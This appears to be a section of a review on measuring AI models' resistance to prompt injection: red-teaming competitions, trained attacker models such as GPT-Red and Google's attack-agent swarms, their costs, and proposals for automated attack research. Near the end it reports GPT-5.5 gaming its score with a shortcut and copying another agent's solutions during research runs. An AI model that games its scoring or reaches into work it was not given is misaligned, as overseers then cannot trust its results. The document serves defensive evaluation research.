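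Publishing the attacks lets anyone check the results, but also train models on the attacks. Withholding them from the public only partly prevents this, because the developers whose models will face the next test still receive the data.

The saved attacks became less effective within months. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI replayed human attacks from the competition against GPT-5.6 and found no real successes. They describe these attacks as held out, so direct training on them shouldn't explain the result. In a Google DeepMind paper from November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues similarly report that attacks from Gray Swan's arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

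This figure comes from attacks carried over from the arena, so it measures how well old human attacks still work. Kurakin and colleagues take it as a sign that human red teaming in the arena is close to saturation, but the same attackers might do much better if they could attack the new models directly. Readers of a developer's safety report should therefore check whether a "competition" score comes from a live contest or from a replay of its saved attacks.

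Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists later rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty, which Reflection co-sponsors, for attacks on agents as customers use them. However, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page lists no results from the later rounds. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether live attackers now find fewer weaknesses or just different ones.

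### Two other competitions

Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute held a contest in spring 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and paid out $171,800. In March and April 2026, entrants in a smaller contest wrote attacking and defending programs instead of attacking by hand. That contest used the scenarios from *Adaptive Adversaries*, the benchmark by Jain and colleagues.

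| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People | 464 people | 22 programs |
| Targets | 22 models | 13 models | 21 defenses on one open model |
| Scenarios or behaviors | 44 | 41 | 21 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 | 17,584 battles of up to 10 rounds |
| Successes | 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) | 3,439 (19.6%) |

The two Gray Swan contests used different scenarios and models, and the later one usually required attackers to hide what the agent had done, so their nearly equal overall success rates don't show that models had stopped improving. No target in either contest resisted every attacker. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's results, Zou reports that attackers broke all 50 agents, with about one violation in every 25 chats.

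The programming contest solved the problem of unequal effort by running every attacking program against every other team's defense twice in each scenario, apart from about a hundred missing battles. All entrants used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so differences in the results came from the programs around it. Of the defenses that ran reliably, the best failed in 8.5% of battles and the worst in 32.2%. The organizers' simple baseline failed in 29.6%.

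The better defenses did not succeed just by refusing everything. In separate tests with harmless requests, the median team gave a useful answer on the first attempt 96.6% of the time, and teams with low attack success rates did about as well as the others. These tests are only a rough check because they used different scenarios and possibly different versions of the programs.

Technical failures also distorted the contest's scores. The original results counted 838 battles as wins for the attacker because the defending program had crashed or returned an error. When Jain and colleagues later excluded these battles, the gap between the best and worst defenses shrank from 44.7 points to 26.5.

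### Attackers that developers train

OpenAI built an attacker, GPT-Red, by training a version of GPT-5.5 to write prompt injections. GPT-Red could send trial attacks to a model, read what the model did and revise its text before submitting a final version. OpenAI trained the defending models at the same time, so the attacker had to keep finding new approaches. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train and test GPT-5.6.

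GPT-Red's live attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in OpenAI's copy of the late-2025 competition. In other tests, which used strong saved attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, between 11% and just under 50% of attacks succeeded. Some of those successes may be grading errors, but the low success rate in the competition scenarios didn't carry over to every kind of task.

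The tests ran without the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, which should make attacks easier. They also provide little evidence about long conversations. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks than on prompt injections. OpenAI still used the fixed set of difficult conversations that had replaced its saturated test to check whether its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 refused material it should refuse.

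Google has trained its models against automated attackers too. SecurityWeek reports that it fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on injections written by its own red-teaming system. The November 2026 study by Kurakin and colleagues tested later Gemini models with a group of 16 attack agents. The agents work in eight pairs, post notes for one another and build on the best attacks found so far. Together they can try up to 320 injections per scenario. These are the success rates within the first 150 tries, by attacking model:

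| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash (%) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (%) | Gemini 4 Argon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |

A tester who used any of the three Flash models as the attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. But when Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% with the full budget.

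The 34% here and the less than 1% in the arena replay come from tests with different goals as well as different attackers. The arena attacker wanted something harmful, while the attacker in the new test wanted a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals so that a model couldn't pass by recognizing danger. Their result is good evidence that Gemini 4 Argon can still follow instructions it should ignore, but it doesn't establish that a third of harmful injections would work.

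A small test on AgentDojo, an older benchmark, suggests how much the conditions matter. The test covered 80 scenarios and left Google's additional defenses on. A version of the new attacker run by a different model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 scenarios within 25 tries, and an openly available attack program broke it in 2.

The agents also did much better when they could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started each one without saved strategies, and in 95% when it could add each successful strategy to a shared list. An evaluation that resets its attacker after every case may therefore seriously underestimate a persistent attacker. But an attacker that keeps learning is stronger in the last scenario than in the first, so the order of the scenarios can affect the result.

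Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 with Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan. The Beam report also covers Shade, so more than one developer's evaluations now include the same vendor's attacker.

### Cost, and contests that find nothing

Jain and colleagues estimate that the 945 controlled battles in *Adaptive Adversaries* took about 26,000 model calls and 110 million tokens. Google's method can send 32,000 injections to a single target over its 100 scenarios when it uses the full budget. Training GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Few universities or small companies could afford that training, and GPT-Red would be dangerous to share.

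By comparison, public competitions get attacks cheaply. Both Gray Swan contests paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, although that figure excludes staff, computing and the time of participants who won nothing.

An informal contest can cost even less. Willison (2026) describes one in which the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against following instructions in emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. The tokens cost $500.

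If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit:

$$p\le \frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{6000}=0.05\%$$

This figure is reassuring about the emails people sent, but it is much weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the average participant tried only three times. In the controlled battles by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 never failed in the first round but sometimes did in later ones. A contest with fewer people and more attempts per person would be a harder test.

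### When everybody uses the same attacker

A standard attack agent would make results easier to compare and would let a small team test a defense without inventing its own attack. But developers would soon train against it. Let $A_0$ be the standard attacker and $\mathcal A$ the attackers that a target $f$ may really face, including $A_0$. With the same budget $k$,

$$R_k(f,A_0)\le\max_{A\in\mathcal A}R_k(f,A)$$

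Training against $A_0$ lowers the left side, but it lowers the right side only if the target also learns to resist the strongest of the other attackers. For example, the model trained on ActorAttack's dialogues resisted ActorAttack but not X-Teaming.

OpenAI's low score for GPT-5.6 carries some of this risk, because GPT-Red wrote attacks for the model's training and then attacked it live in its evaluation. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several models with different weaknesses produced more variety. More varied attacks should make the defense broader, but a test by an attacker not used in training would be more convincing.

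In tests by Jain and colleagues, adding two other attacking models to Claude Opus 4.6 exposed no new scenarios against Claude, one against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. That comparison overstates the benefit of using several attackers, because the three had triple the budget and two inputs counted as distinct if their wording differed at all.

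In one added scenario, the target runs a shop in a game. Claude won none of its 15 battles in this scenario, while GPT-5.4, the weakest attacker overall, won eight. But in a later experiment, Claude won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini in the same scenario. A tester who runs an attacker only a few times may mistake bad luck for a weakness in that scenario.

A developer could keep at least one attacker out of training and replace it once its results have influenced a release. Competitions do some of this automatically because new people bring ideas that no developer has trained on yet. Their attacks then become training data, so competitions must recur to keep providing this benefit.

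### Should automated attack research be a minimum?

*Claudini*, the project in which coding agents improved gradient attacks, proposes that any published defense should have to withstand an agent that studies it, writes new attack algorithms and tests them. The paper argues that if a defense can't, claims that it is robust are not credible. Human experts are scarce, and researchers often test their own defenses with attacks at default settings. An agent can at least tune and combine those attacks.

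The proposal has the same appeal that AutoAttack had for image classifiers, and several of the same problems. *Claudini*'s algorithms need the target's weights, which outside testers of a commercial system don't have. This is a problem with the particular method more than with the principle, since AutoRISE and Google's group of agents work from a target's responses.

Attack agents' dependence on earlier attacks is harder to avoid. On one optimization task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an error of 0.12 when it started with the full library of published methods and 2.12 when it started with only one of them. An agent can draw on a large literature of gradient attacks, but the literature on multi-turn attacks is smaller, and there may be none for a new kind of defense. The same rule would then be hard for some defenses to meet and easy for others.

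Results also vary with the agent. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, while GPT-5.5's best succeeded 92% of the time. On the optimization task, GPT-5.5's best legitimate algorithm had about eight times the error of Claude's on new cases. If a rule required only that a defense survive automated research, developers could choose a weak agent or stop it early. The rule would need to fix the agent, the budget, the target's conditions and the other details that make adaptive results comparable. The fixed agent would then become another standard attacker that developers could train against.

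Someone would still have to supervise the agent. In one run, GPT-5.5 took only eight attempts to find a shortcut that scored well without improving the attack. The shortcut also had the lowest error on new cases of the same task, so a held-out test would not have exposed it. The researchers told the agent not to use it. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent that was using the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. An agent that attacks through conversation and gets its score from a judge model would have more ways to cheat, and its successes would be harder to check.

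Agents can also miss attacks that exist. *Claudini* cites a 2025 benchmark of defenses for image classifiers in which the best agents broke only 21% of the real research defenses. Agents have improved since then, but Google's results show the same problem on a current model, where three attackers found nothing and a stronger one succeeded.

These objections count more against treating a pass as proof of safety, which *Claudini* doesn't propose, than against using the test to reject defenses. If an agent breaks a defense under conditions the defense's designers claimed it could handle, and a person confirms that the attacks are real, the defense is broken even if another agent would have failed. For multi-turn defenses, the proposal still lacks a shared collection of attack programs for an agent to start from and a judge that the agent can't easily fool.
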